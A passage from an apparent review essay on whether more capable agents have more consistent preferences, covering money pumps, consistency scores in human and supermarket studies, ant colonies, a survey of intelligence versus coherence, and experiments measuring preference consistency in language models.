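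The circle depends on the animal's reserves, but a later result doesn't. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* reports that McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed that the best choices can go in a circle if the options available now indicate which will be available soon, and at least one option takes a different amount of time from the others. The page mentions a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. With figures of our own, suppose she has 20 weeks left before she retires. House A would make her £20,000 in 20 weeks. House C would make £12,000 in 8 weeks. House B is one of a row of identical terraces that would each make £8,000 in 6 weeks, and if one is for sale now, others will be later.

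If she can choose between A and B, she should take B, because she can renovate three terraces and make £24,000. Between B and C, she should take C and then renovate two terraces, for £28,000. But between A and C she should take A, because after C she would have nothing else to work on. If all three are for sale, she should take C. Adding terraces that she doesn't choose first therefore reverses her choice between A and C.

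The developer wants only money and the animal wants only to survive, and each pursues its goal perfectly. Their choices go in a circle because the value of an option depends on what else will be available afterwards, which the labels A, B and C leave out. Nor could a trader easily exploit the animal. It chooses to feed at A while C is nearby, but it wouldn't give up its access to C in exchange for A, because C is its insurance. These cases are therefore good evidence that a competent agent can make choices that look intransitive, but not that an agent can do well with goals that really are circular.

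An experimenter could easily mistake good choices for bad ones. *Are Animals As Irrational As Humans?* (2004) explains that animals, unlike people, have to learn about their options through training. In the study it describes, *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik suggest that an experiment may unintentionally put animals in different bodily states, which may account for some of their apparent irrationality. A hungrier animal, for example, may have reason to choose differently.

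### Consistent procedures

A defender of consistency can say much the same about Omar. His bookings vary, but he uses the same procedure every summer, and it is the best one for his tastes and costs. On this view, an effective agent has to be consistent in how it chooses procedures, even if those procedures produce conflicting choices.

The formula for resource rationality supports this reply, because it contains a utility function U. Without a stable U, there is no fact about which procedure is best. If Nadia weighs research heavily at the laboratory and lightly at home, she will get different answers on Monday morning and Monday evening. So resource rationality allows for choices that conflict because thinking takes time and effort, but it doesn't allow for conflicting goals in the same way.

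However, this reply leads to a regress. To work out that he should inspect nine cottages, Omar has to know how their values are distributed and solve a small mathematical problem. That also takes effort, so he should first ask whether it is worthwhile, and then whether asking that question is worthwhile. If he had to use another procedure to choose each procedure, he would never look at a cottage.

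In Omar's case, the regress does little harm because a rough answer is nearly as good as the exact one. If he inspects any number of cottages between 5 and 15, he loses less than 3 points compared with the best fixed plan, so finding the best number is not worth 3 points of effort. But this only works if he knows a rough answer will do, and in an unfamiliar situation he may be badly wrong about that.

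The regress can also end because evolution, training, habit or custom, rather than the agent's own reasoning, has supplied the procedure for deciding. *Irrational choice and the value of information* uses this point in reply to Gigerenzer and the economist Reinhard Selten, who wanted a theory of bounded rationality without optimisation because real creatures can't do the calculations. The paper agrees that animals don't calculate the best choice, but argues that a model of the best choice can still explain what they do, since natural selection has shaped the mechanisms they use.

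Natural selection acts on how well a behavioural rule does overall. In *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) note that several rules may do equally well in the environment where a species evolved, but some of them may do very badly in a new one, such as a laboratory. A rat that keeps working for food it no longer wants may be using a habit that serves it well elsewhere. But an agent whose rules come from different sources may not have a consistent way of choosing among them. For example, someone may bargain as her parents taught her, invest as her employer taught her and choose food as evolution shaped her to, valuing money differently each time.

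The reply also risks becoming true of everyone. If we can assume that thinking takes as much mental effort as we like, we can show that any behaviour is the best available, just as Shah's construction shows that a twitching robot maximises utility. For example, we could explain why a man never compares prices by assuming that he finds arithmetic unbearable. To test whether someone's procedure is good, we need to measure the effort separately, for example by how long he takes or how many options he examines. The claim that competent agents choose their procedures consistently then becomes a factual claim that could be false.

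### How long inconsistency stays affordable

A careless search is reasonable for Omar because the worst it can do is spoil a holiday. Suppose he becomes a travel agent and has to choose one cottage design for 10,000 customers, each of whom values it as he does. Each inspection still subtracts 1 from the result, but the choice is now worth up to 1,000,000, and the best fixed plan is to inspect 999 designs. If 1,000 are on offer, the higher stakes lead him to look at nearly all of them and make nearly the same choice every time, even though his thinking is no better than before.

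This suggests that inconsistency is tolerable only as long as the agent's limited abilities keep the damage small. Someone who changes her mind every week about where to build a shed wastes some timber, but the same habit would do serious damage across a county if she could have a motorway built in a day. Suppose an agent produces 100 units a week and loses 10 per cent of this to inconsistency. If preventing the loss would take 15 units' worth of effort, the agent does better to accept it. If its output rises to 1,000 units and the other figures stay the same, it loses 100 units a week and should make the effort.

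Ability can also make inconsistency less harmful. Franklin's good memory made up for his untidy papers until it failed him in old age. A rich company can survive a contradictory strategy that would bankrupt a small one. But this works only if the losses can be recovered. Someone who destroys the only surviving copy of something and later decides she wanted it can't replace it with a larger income.

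Evolution seems to have favored consistency where mistakes are serious and frequent. Arkes and colleagues report that in one species of fish whose males fight over territory, a male can work out other males' ranks by watching them fight. If he sees A beat B and B beat C, he treats A as stronger than C without having seen those two fight. A fish that couldn't do this might challenge the strongest male and be badly injured. This ability doesn't imply that the fish has consistent preferences about everything else.

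Institutions can reduce the effort of being consistent by settling a question once for everyone. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment in which legal professionals and law students judged realistic rape cases that depended on DNA evidence. Of the professionals, 45 per cent found the defendant guilty when they read the evidence as probabilities, and 32 per cent did when they read it as numbers of people, such as how many in 100,000 would match by chance. The share who correctly worked out the chance that the DNA was the defendant's rose from 13 to 68 per cent with the second format. A court that required all experts to use that format would treat defendants more equally, without any judge having to compare her verdicts with those of other judges.

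Cheaper thinking ought to reduce inconsistency as well. If each inspection costs Omar c instead of 1, his best fixed plan is to inspect about 10/√c − 1 cottages, and it leaves him with

$$100 - 20\sqrt{c} + c$$

If looking becomes a hundred times cheaper, he inspects 99 cottages and nets about 98. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, he inspects 999 of the 1,000 and nets 99.8. By then he will nearly always book the same cottage.

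If the website grows to a million cottages, though, two random searches of 999 cottages will almost never lead to the same booking. Each search still finds Omar a cottage worth about 99.9, so he loses almost nothing through his reversals, even though a count of them would show him to be as inconsistent as ever. A capable agent could therefore remain very inconsistent by that count after removing nearly all the waste.

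In other tasks, the work grows so quickly that extra speed helps little. If someone has five options at each step of a plan and tries every sequence, thinking a hundred times faster lets her plan fewer than three steps further. If she attempts much longer plans, she will still have to leave most of the possible sequences unexamined.

A more capable agent may also take on more projects, and the number of pairs that might conflict grows faster than the number of projects. Ten projects make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. An agent that only gets better at its existing ten projects has no new pairs to reconcile. One commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* expects new projects to keep turning up and sees no need for them to fit well with the old ones.

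## Whether more capable people, animals and organisations are more consistent

A more capable agent can reconcile its projects with less effort, but it may also have more of them to reconcile. So we can't tell from theory alone whether more capable agents are more consistent. To find out, researchers need separate measures of consistency and of what the agent achieves. Economists have had a measure of consistency since the 1970s, at least for people spending a budget.

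### Scoring a shopper

Suppose a woman has £10 a week to spend on apples and bread rolls, and she spends all of it. In the first week an apple costs £1 and a roll £2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 rolls. In the second week an apple costs £2 and a roll £1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 rolls.

In the first week, the second basket would have cost 4 × £1 + 2 × £2 = £8. In the second week, the first basket would also have cost £8. Each week she turned down a basket she could have bought with £2 to spare, so her purchases are inconsistent by the test that Camille and colleagues gave to people with ventromedial damage. If she had bought each basket in the other week, she would have got the same food for £4 less.

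The economist Sydney Afriat proposed a way to score such contradictions in 1972. We count a basket as one she turned down only if it cost no more than some fraction e of what she spent. If p is the list of prices and x the basket she bought, she turned down basket y when

$$e\,(p \cdot x) \;\ge\; p \cdot y$$

Her score is the largest e, up to 1, at which her choices no longer contradict each other. At e = 0.9 the limit is £9, so she could still have bought each £8 basket with money to spare, and the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8 the limit is £8, so she could only just have afforded the other basket and might be indifferent between the two. This removes the contradiction, so her score is 0.8. A shopper with no contradictions scores 1.

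*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three alternatives, which give quite different numbers for the same two purchases.

| Measure | What it reports | Her result |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat's score | The largest fraction of her budgets at which the contradictions disappear | 0.8 |
| Houtman-Maks index | The largest share of her choices that fit together | 0.5 |
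| Money pump index | The share of her spending that a trader could extract from a contradiction, on average | 0.2 |
| Minimum cost index | The cost of the cheapest set of comparisons we would have to ignore, as a share of her spending | 0.1 |

Afriat's score depends on how serious the contradictions are, not how many there are. Someone who contradicts herself badly once in 25 purchases may score the same as someone who does it all the time, whereas the Houtman-Maks index would give them different scores.

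### Consistency and household wealth

The best-known attempt to connect consistency with success is *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013), which tested 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants saw a sloping line on a graph and chose a position on it. The position determined how many points went into each of two accounts, which were equally likely to pay out. The slope determined how many points participants had to give up in one account to gain a point in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round and one account, and participants were paid 25 euro cents for each point they had put in that account in that round.

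The average score was 0.881, so participants' budgets would have to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions. Students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version with twice as many choices. In the Dutch sample, people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points below those with high incomes. People with less education scored 2.6 points below those with more, and old people scored 5.1 points below the young.

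The researchers then looked at wealth because it results from many decisions of different kinds. They counted savings, investments, property and business assets minus debts, but not pensions. In their main analysis of 517 households, they compared each household's wealth with the score of the person who handled its finances. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18 per cent more wealth, after adjusting for income, age, education, occupation and household composition. For a household with the median wealth of €93,000, that is about €17,000. The estimate ranged from 15 to 19 per cent across analyses, and the published version of *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the same range.

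Something else could explain the link between consistency and wealth, so the researchers also controlled for household income two and four years earlier, willingness to take risks, conscientiousness and how likely people thought they were to reach 80. None of these changed the estimate much. They also used a three-question test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 12 per cent more wealth, and controlling for test scores somewhat weakened the link between consistency and wealth. Three questions are a crude measure of intelligence, and not everyone answered them, so intelligence may explain more of the link than this analysis suggests.

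A perfect score doesn't guarantee sensible choices either. Someone who puts all her points in the left-hand account every time scores 1, because her choices fit the rule that only the left-hand account matters. But the accounts are equally likely to pay, so when points are cheaper on the right, she could get more points with the same chance of being paid. To detect this, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with their mirror images, in which the accounts trade places. By this stricter standard, the average score fell to 0.733. The stricter score didn't improve predictions of wealth once they took the original score into account. They suggest that it is a noisier measure of the same ability.

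People with higher consistency scores were more likely to own a home, which Dutch tax law strongly favours, and kept less of their wealth in accounts that pay little interest. Avoiding money pumps didn't make the wealthier households richer, and consistency may not have caused these financial choices either. A careful person might both choose consistently in the experiment and notice that a mortgage has tax advantages, or people with more money may get more practice at financial choices. The study is therefore better evidence that consistency accompanies success than that consistency produces it.

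### The same people in a supermarket

If consistency is a general trait, people who are consistent in an experiment should also be consistent when they shop. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had records of the meat and vegetables these customers bought over 24 consecutive months, and they gave the same people 22 choices much like the Dutch ones. Consistency in the experiment did not correlate with consistency in the supermarket on any of the four measures they used.

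In a second experiment, 302 customers divided money between risky accounts, between themselves and another person, and between foods. Their consistency scores on the three tasks were moderately correlated, so people who were more consistent about gambles also tended to be more consistent about food. In the supermarket records, though, people who were consistent about one type of food were only slightly more likely to be consistent about another, and the same was true from one period to another.

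Consistency may be several skills, so that a person can have one and lack another, which would make it hard to say whether capable people are more consistent in general. But the supermarket scores may also measure the wrong thing, because a family that wants stew in winter and salad in summer can look inconsistent even if it knows exactly what it wants all year. Supermarket consistency did vary with the season, the time of day and discounts, while consistency in the experiment depended more on learning, simple rules and cognitive ability. The correlations within the supermarket also improved when the researchers made stronger assumptions about people's preferences.

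Both interpretations limit what we can learn from the wealth study. Chen and colleagues cite later research that links consistency scores to education, occupation, expensive borrowing, income and wealth, and work from 2023 that suggests consistency may help explain differences in development between countries. But if a score from choices about risky accounts doesn't predict how consistently someone buys vegetables, general consistency probably isn't why the score predicts wealth. The score may instead measure how well she handles unfamiliar numerical problems, a skill that would help her choose a mortgage.

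### Tests of decision-making competence

Psychologists have tried to measure good decision-making more broadly, as "decision-making competence". *Decision-Making Competence* (2019) defines this as the ability to follow principles from models of rational choice. It therefore differs from goal-directed competence, and is closer to a measure of consistency than of achievement.

Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007), in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, gave seven tasks to people from varied backgrounds. Some of the tasks test consistency directly. For example, people should make the same choice whether they read how many patients a treatment saves or how many it fails to save. Other tasks test different skills, such as whether people's confidence in their answers matches how often they are right. People who did well on one task tended to do well on the others,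 so the researchers combined the results into one index, which was related to social and economic status, cognitive ability and the way people said they made decisions.

They also asked people about bad outcomes in their lives that better decisions might have prevented, such as missing a flight. The index correlated at 0.29 with avoiding such outcomes, according to UBC Sauder's summary page for the test, *Adult Decision Making Competence*. This is about as strong as the link in the Dunedin study between childhood self-control and financial preparation at 45, and accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in avoiding these outcomes. People who said they decided on the spur of the moment or put decisions off scored lower on the index (correlations of −0.29 and −0.21 respectively). Relying on other people's advice was not correlated with scores.

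These outcomes reflect everyday competence better than wealth does, since hardly anyone wants to miss a flight. But people reported them from memory, and the index mixes consistency with accuracy and the ability to apply rules. A person might avoid trouble because she judges risks accurately, even if her choices change with the wording of a question. To find out whether inconsistency itself harms people, we need to see what happens to them when they are inconsistent.

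### Looking for the costs of inconsistency

Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature for evidence that inconsistency harms people and found very little. They started with money pumps and found 107 articles, none of which showed anyone being repeatedly exploited because of circular preferences.

Next they looked for the costs of preference reversals, in which someone chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. A well-known example uses two bets. The first gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The second gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the first bet but put a higher price on the second.

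A trader can exploit someone who prefers the safer of two bets but would sell it for less than the riskier one. Suppose a woman has $2, and would sell the safer bet for $3 and the riskier one for $5. The trader sells her the riskier bet for $5, which leaves her $3 in debt. He then offers her the safer bet in exchange, and she accepts because she prefers it. Finally he buys the safer bet from her for $3, which clears her debt but leaves her with no bet and no money.

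Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, only four tested whether people who made them lost anything as a result. In those experiments, people who lost money this way soon learned to avoid it:

- In one, reversals fell from 33 per cent of choices to about half that rate after three rounds of exploitation, and below 5 per cent after nine.
- In another, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades.
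- In a third, they disappeared in all but 2 of 54 participants after three rounds.
- In the fourth, they remained about as common as before, though they had been rare to begin with, and the average loss from each fell by 39 per cent.

The results for other kinds of inconsistency were similar. Two hundred publications dealt with people whose preference between two options changes when a third becomes available, and none showed that this harmed them. Hundreds of studies show that wording affects people's choices, but only a few experiments on negotiation measured anything like harm, and they did so indirectly, through business students' course grades. When one of the three researchers asked roughly 1,000 specialists for examples of incoherence making people poorer, sicker or less accurate, they suggested ten studies. The only one that needed a closer look found that people made hypothetical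 bets that broke a basic rule of probability, but it didn't test whether they would keep doing so once it cost them money.

In 2005 Parker and Fischhoff found that people who did badly on a set of decision problems also took more harmful risks. Studies of this kind are used as evidence for decision-making competence, but Arkes and colleagues also rejected this one, because it didn't connect any particular inconsistency to worse results in the same part of life. That is a reasonable standard for showing that inconsistency does harm, but it is hard to meet, because most people never find out what they would have gained by choosing differently.

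Two other studies found no advantage in being consistent. In one, 125 academics, nearly all economists, answered questions about a screening test for prostate cancer. There was zero correlation between how well their probability estimates fitted together and how close the estimates were to the medical evidence, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In the other, more than 800 people worked through 72 problems about money, and those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who didn't. This was still true after adjusting for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school. The result seems to conflict with the Dutch one, although it concerns earnings within an experiment, while the Dutch study measured wealth accumulated over many years.

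Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs isn't evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or may have found none and been unable to publish the result. The exploitation experiments also partly support the other side, because people did lose money through their reversals, at least at first, and most of them then became more consistent. Grace and Omohundro would expect this of an agent that can notice its losses and change. It also suggests that researchers find so few human money pumps because people easily notice the losses and stop.

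The health authority that puts two different prices on a life gets no such warning, so we can learn little from the experiments about its kind of inconsistency, which is probably the most wasteful.

### Ants, slime moulds and people

In 2013 the psychologist Keith Stanovich argued that people often violate the axioms more than other animals do, even though people are more capable, and that this is not paradoxical. Like Thorstad, he thought people are less consistent partly because they respond to more features of a choice. An animal with no manners, for example, would have taken the last apple, which Mr. Polite left.

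Stanovich gave two further reasons. People value some actions for what they express, such as voting in an election that one vote won't decide. They also have wants about their wants. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish she didn't, so whatever she does conflicts with something she prefers. A simpler animal just wants the food in front of it. On this account, animals are more consistent because they have fewer ways to be inconsistent, not because they make better decisions.

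In experiments on how ants choose nests, whole colonies were more consistent than single ants. Some ants move to a new nest when the old one is damaged, and they prefer dark sites with narrow entrances. If one site is darker and another has a narrower entrance, neither is clearly better. Adding a third site that is clearly worse than one of them shouldn't change which of the first two the ants choose. Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt found in 2009 that it didn't change the choices of whole colonies. Takao Sasaki and Pratt later found that it did change the choices of single ants.

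The proposed explanation is that most ants in a colony visit only one site. Each ant recruits others more readily the better its site is, so the colony chooses without any ant comparing the options. A single ant that visits all the sites has to compare them, and the poor site distorts the comparison. This is how a colony can be more consistent than its ants. A company board can be less consistent than its directors, for example when its majority votes favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. A larger agent's consistency therefore depends on how its parts combine their judgments, as well as on how much it can do.

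Simple organisms can be inconsistent too. Arkes and colleagues cite research by Latty and Beekman on a slime mould, which has no brain, as evidence that creatures other than people also change their preference between two options when a third appears. Results from one kind of choice, such as where to nest, can't establish how consistent a species is in general. Nobody has given ants, slime moulds and people a comparable set of choices covering most of what each does.

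### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein tried to compare very different agents by asking people to judge them. He recruited 14 acquaintances, all of whom had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 in all. Five people, one of whom had also drawn up a list, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The starting order was random, and he didn't tell the judges what he expected to find.

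He averaged each entity's position across the judges. Within each group (living creatures, institutions and AI models), entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Judges also ranked AI models as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. He suggested that evolution might explain this difference, because greater intelligence survives only if it helps an animal to reproduce.

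The judges largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. One reason may be that Sohl-Dickstein's question combined several senses of coherence. A judge who takes coherence to mean having a single purpose will give a low rank to a university that teaches, does research and runs sports teams. A judge who takes it to mean coordination between parts may rank the same university high if its departments rarely get in each other's way. The average of the two ranks measures neither quality. Sohl-Dickstein points out that the overall trend was larger than the statistical uncertainty in the averages. That makes the trend less likely to be an accident of which judges happened to disagree, but we still don't know which senses of coherence they were judging.

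He called the survey a pilot, with suggestive results from a small group of similar people. Some of the rankings are also surprising. According to one commenter, only two of the five judges thought that GPT-3, an early large language model, was more intelligent than an oak tree. At least one judge ranked every institution above every individual person for intelligence, reasoning that institutions are made of people.

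The main reply in the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* is that we see more intelligent things in more varied settings. A sea anemone does much the same thing wherever we find it. A person behaves differently at work, at a funeral and on a beach, and this variety can look like incoherence even if she has good reasons for it. Sohl-Dickstein himself raised the related possibility that a crow with sensible plans may seem less coherent to us than a sea anemone if we understand fewer of the crow's actions.

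Another commenter rejected the explanation from settings. Ants live in far more places than sloths, and thermostats work everywhere from deep-sea vents to space probes. The commenter argued that the difference lies in the variety of behaviour. An amoeba and a person can occupy the same place, but the person does far more there, because complicated behaviour gives her more power over her surroundings. The commenter also noted that judges ranked the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, although it makes laws that bind everyone in the country. So even if the survey is right about coherence, an agent with little coherence can still have large effects.

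More options also make mistakes more conspicuous. If a man leaves a window open with the heating on, he seems to be working against himself. A thermostat would also heat the room with the window open, but nobody calls it incoherent, because it can't close windows. The man can close the window, so we notice when he doesn't. His mistake is a genuine failure of coordination, unlike the variety in the sea anemone example, but it is better evidence of what he could have done than of how much he achieves.

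The way the volunteers chose institutions may have produced part of the result. Suppose that half of intelligent institutions and half of unintelligent ones are coherent, and that an institution becomes well known enough to be listed only if it is intelligent, coherent or both. Half of the intelligent institutions on the list will then be coherent, but all of the unintelligent ones will be. Intelligent institutions will seem less coherent, although the two qualities are unrelated in the full population. The same selection effect could apply to the well-known people on the list, but it is a less plausible explanation for the animals and plants. One commenter thought judges were treating any animal or plant with simple behaviour as coherent. An oak tree in a box won't pull a lever that gives it water, however dry it gets, yet it seems more coherent than a rat because its behaviour is easier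 to describe.

Given these objections, the survey is weak evidence about preference consistency, which it did not measure. It is better evidence that people find clever things harder to describe as pursuing one goal, which would be true even of a clever agent whose many goals were fully consistent with each other. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to Anthropic's 2026 paper using the survey as a separate line of evidence.

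Sohl-Dickstein wanted later studies to replace opinions about coherence with measurements. For an animal or a company, he suggested measuring how much of a scarce resource, such as food, time or staff, goes to activities unrelated to survival and reproduction or to the company's mission. He admitted that this requires awkward decisions, such as whether an animal's play helps it to survive or whether fundraising is part of a charity's mission. Such a measure would also count pursuing several goals as incoherence, even if the goals never conflicted. For AI models, he suggested testing whether performance stays the same when the task or the random starting conditions change slightly.

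## Whether more capable AI systems are more coherent

Language models are much easier to test for consistency than ants or oak trees. Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times without it remembering its earlier answers. They can also compare small and large models that one company has built in similar ways. Some researchers have used these methods to study whether a model's preferences are consistent with one another, and others to study whether it repeats the same mistakes.

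### Forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first, and counted how often it chose each. Then they looked for an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome that best fitted the choices in this formula:

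$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The function Φ turns the gap between two outcomes into a probability. If the gap is zero, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If the gap is 1 and the two variances add up to 1, it chooses the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its prizes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest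 models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

This is the best evidence that preference consistency grows with capability, but part of the trend may come from better reading comprehension. A model too weak to follow the questions will answer almost at random and produce many preference cycles. As models get better at reading, these cycles will disappear even if nothing else about the models changes.

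The trend is also less clear for consistency over time. When models chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, a hyperbolic curve fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models', while an exponential curve fitted them worse. On a hyperbolic curve, a sum A that arrives in t months is worth A/(1 + kt) today. If k is 0.1, $1,500 in six months is worth about $938, so the model takes $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,000 is worth about $455 and the $1,500 about $536, so the model prefers to wait for the $1,500. After a year it would change its mind and take the $1,000, which an agent with an exponential curve would never do. Mazeika and colleagues didn't offer a choice between two delayed payments, so they didn't observe this reversal, but the curve implies it.

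### The ladder test

Shah's twitching robot shows how easily a utility function can fit behaviour after the fact. A harder test is whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If it prefers a decent generator to a bicycle, it should be at least as likely to choose an excellent generator over the bicycle. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built such a test from some of Mazeika and colleagues' descriptions. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each description by changing a single valued feature. Each description and its six variants formed a seven-step "ladder", and they kept 100 ladders after checks by people and another model.

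They then compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements, 20 times each. This gives a series of seven win rates for each ladder and statement, or 3,000 series for each model. If p₁ is how often the model chooses the worst version over the statement and p₇ how often it chooses the best, the series passes the monotonicity test when

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7$$

For example, a series that rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.90 passes. If it dips from 0.50 to 0.48 on the way, it fails. A fully coherent model would pass nearly every time. The three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much worse than that:

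| GPT-5.4 model | Series passed, reasoning off | Series passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Having a model write out its reasoning before answering made models of every size more consistent, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. But the middle model did best both with and without reasoning, so consistency didn't rise steadily with size. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent. Three models from one family are too few to test this. Size didn't seem to matter much across families either. Llama 3.1, an older and much weaker model with 8 billion parameters, passed 60.0 per cent of the time without reasoning.

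The models could identify the better steps. When Ajayi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 with reasoning compare two steps of a ladder directly, it chose the higher one 99.4 per cent of the time. Its preferences became inconsistent only when the comparison included a third statement.

However, a model can also pass without responding to the ladder. If it never chooses any version of the generator over a particular statement, its win rates are all zero, and a flat line counts as a pass. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent with reasoning, but a separate statistical test detected a trend in only 58.0 per cent of its series, so at least 22 per cent passed with no detectable trend. Some flat lines are sensible, since no generator is worth a human life. But reasoning made detectable trends rarer in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may come from flatter lines.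 Opus 4.6 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the ladders.

Ajayi and colleagues found that models did worst on subjects people disagree about. With reasoning turned on, they passed 39 per cent of the time on personal freedom and 89 per cent on the survival of life and species. The researchers think models may be reproducing contradictions in the human writing they learnt from. That would fit the results, but personal freedom and survival had only three and four ladders, and religion, where models also did poorly, had one.

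### Why the two studies can disagree

A model can fail the ladder test without having circular preferences. Suppose it chooses the fourth generator over the bicycle 90 per cent of the time, the fifth generator over the bicycle 85 per cent of the time, and the fifth generator over the fourth every time. The dip from 90 to 85 fails the test, but the model's usual choices still rank the fifth generator first, then the fourth, then the bicycle. Its preferences would be circular only if the fifth generator's win rate against the bicycle fell below 50 per cent. Small dips are also consistent with the formula with μ and σ, where they count as noise.

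The ladder test is also strict because a model must get all six moves up the ladder right. A model with a 92 per cent chance of getting each move right, independently of the others, would pass only about 61 per cent of the time, close to the 59.5 per cent average in Ajayi and colleagues' study. Neighbouring steps are also close in value, which makes them harder to rank than three outcomes drawn at random from 500, which are usually far apart. Finally, Mazeika and colleagues compared models that differed enormously in ability, and a trend may show only across differences that large.

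Both studies are compatible with a model that has a rough ranking of outcomes but applies it unreliably when two outcomes rank close together. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions whether there is only one ranking. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If it has a single ranking and every item is equally noisy, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b broke this rule in moral dilemmas, and large violations were more frequent than the noise could explain. A model with a single ranking could also break the rule if some items were noisier than others, as Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows. But if the model switches between rankings, it resembles the patients with ventromedial damage, whose choices fitted a ranking on each occasion but not always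 the same one.

### Budgets, labels and prices

Economists have also given language models the kind of budget test that the Dutch households took. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets in choices about risk, time, other people and food. Its average consistency score was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in similar experiments. GPT-3.5 was a weak model even by the standards of the following year, so almost perfect consistency on this test doesn't require much competence.

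Later results are mixed. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen was more consistent than people when dividing money with others, but Llama was less consistent than people when choosing among risky options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and what the choice is about.

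Models can also respond consistently to the relevant features of a choice while being swayed by irrelevant ones. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that several models responded to the economic content of investments much as a textbook rational agent would, but often gave different weights to two identical portfolios when the labels or positions changed. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, hides this inconsistency. For example, a model that always answers "A" would appear indifferent between the two options.

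*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested a model's judgments about someone else's preferences. Some AI agents shop on a person's behalf by asking a language model how much the person would pay for things. If the model estimates that a woman would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The paper found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise such answers. An agent that relied on them might overpay for the exchange even if it had no inconsistent preferences of its own.

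### Whether models act on their preferences

Consistent answers matter for competence only if the preferences they express affect what the system does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure on seven models, with questions about policies and about saving lives across different countries, religions and animal species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices kept back for testing.

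Next they gave each model writing tasks, including essays, translations and summaries of grant proposals. They told the model that a sponsor would fund some outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the task and low in the other. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

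The judges could detect better work. Urging the model to do well produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2 per cent of the time. What the sponsor would fund also affected the models' work. When it was plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5 per cent of the time against work with no sponsor.

This result may mean that the models' rankings are only answers to a questionnaire. It may also reflect how developers train models to do good work for almost any user, just as a good surgeon takes equal care with patients she likes and patients she doesn't. In that case, the test would show no effect even if the preferences were real. Zhou and Ackerman cite other research in which models' preferences did match their advice on donations and the requests they refused. Zhou and Ackerman's own experiment rules out a simple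 link between having a consistent ranking and working harder for the outcomes at the top of it.

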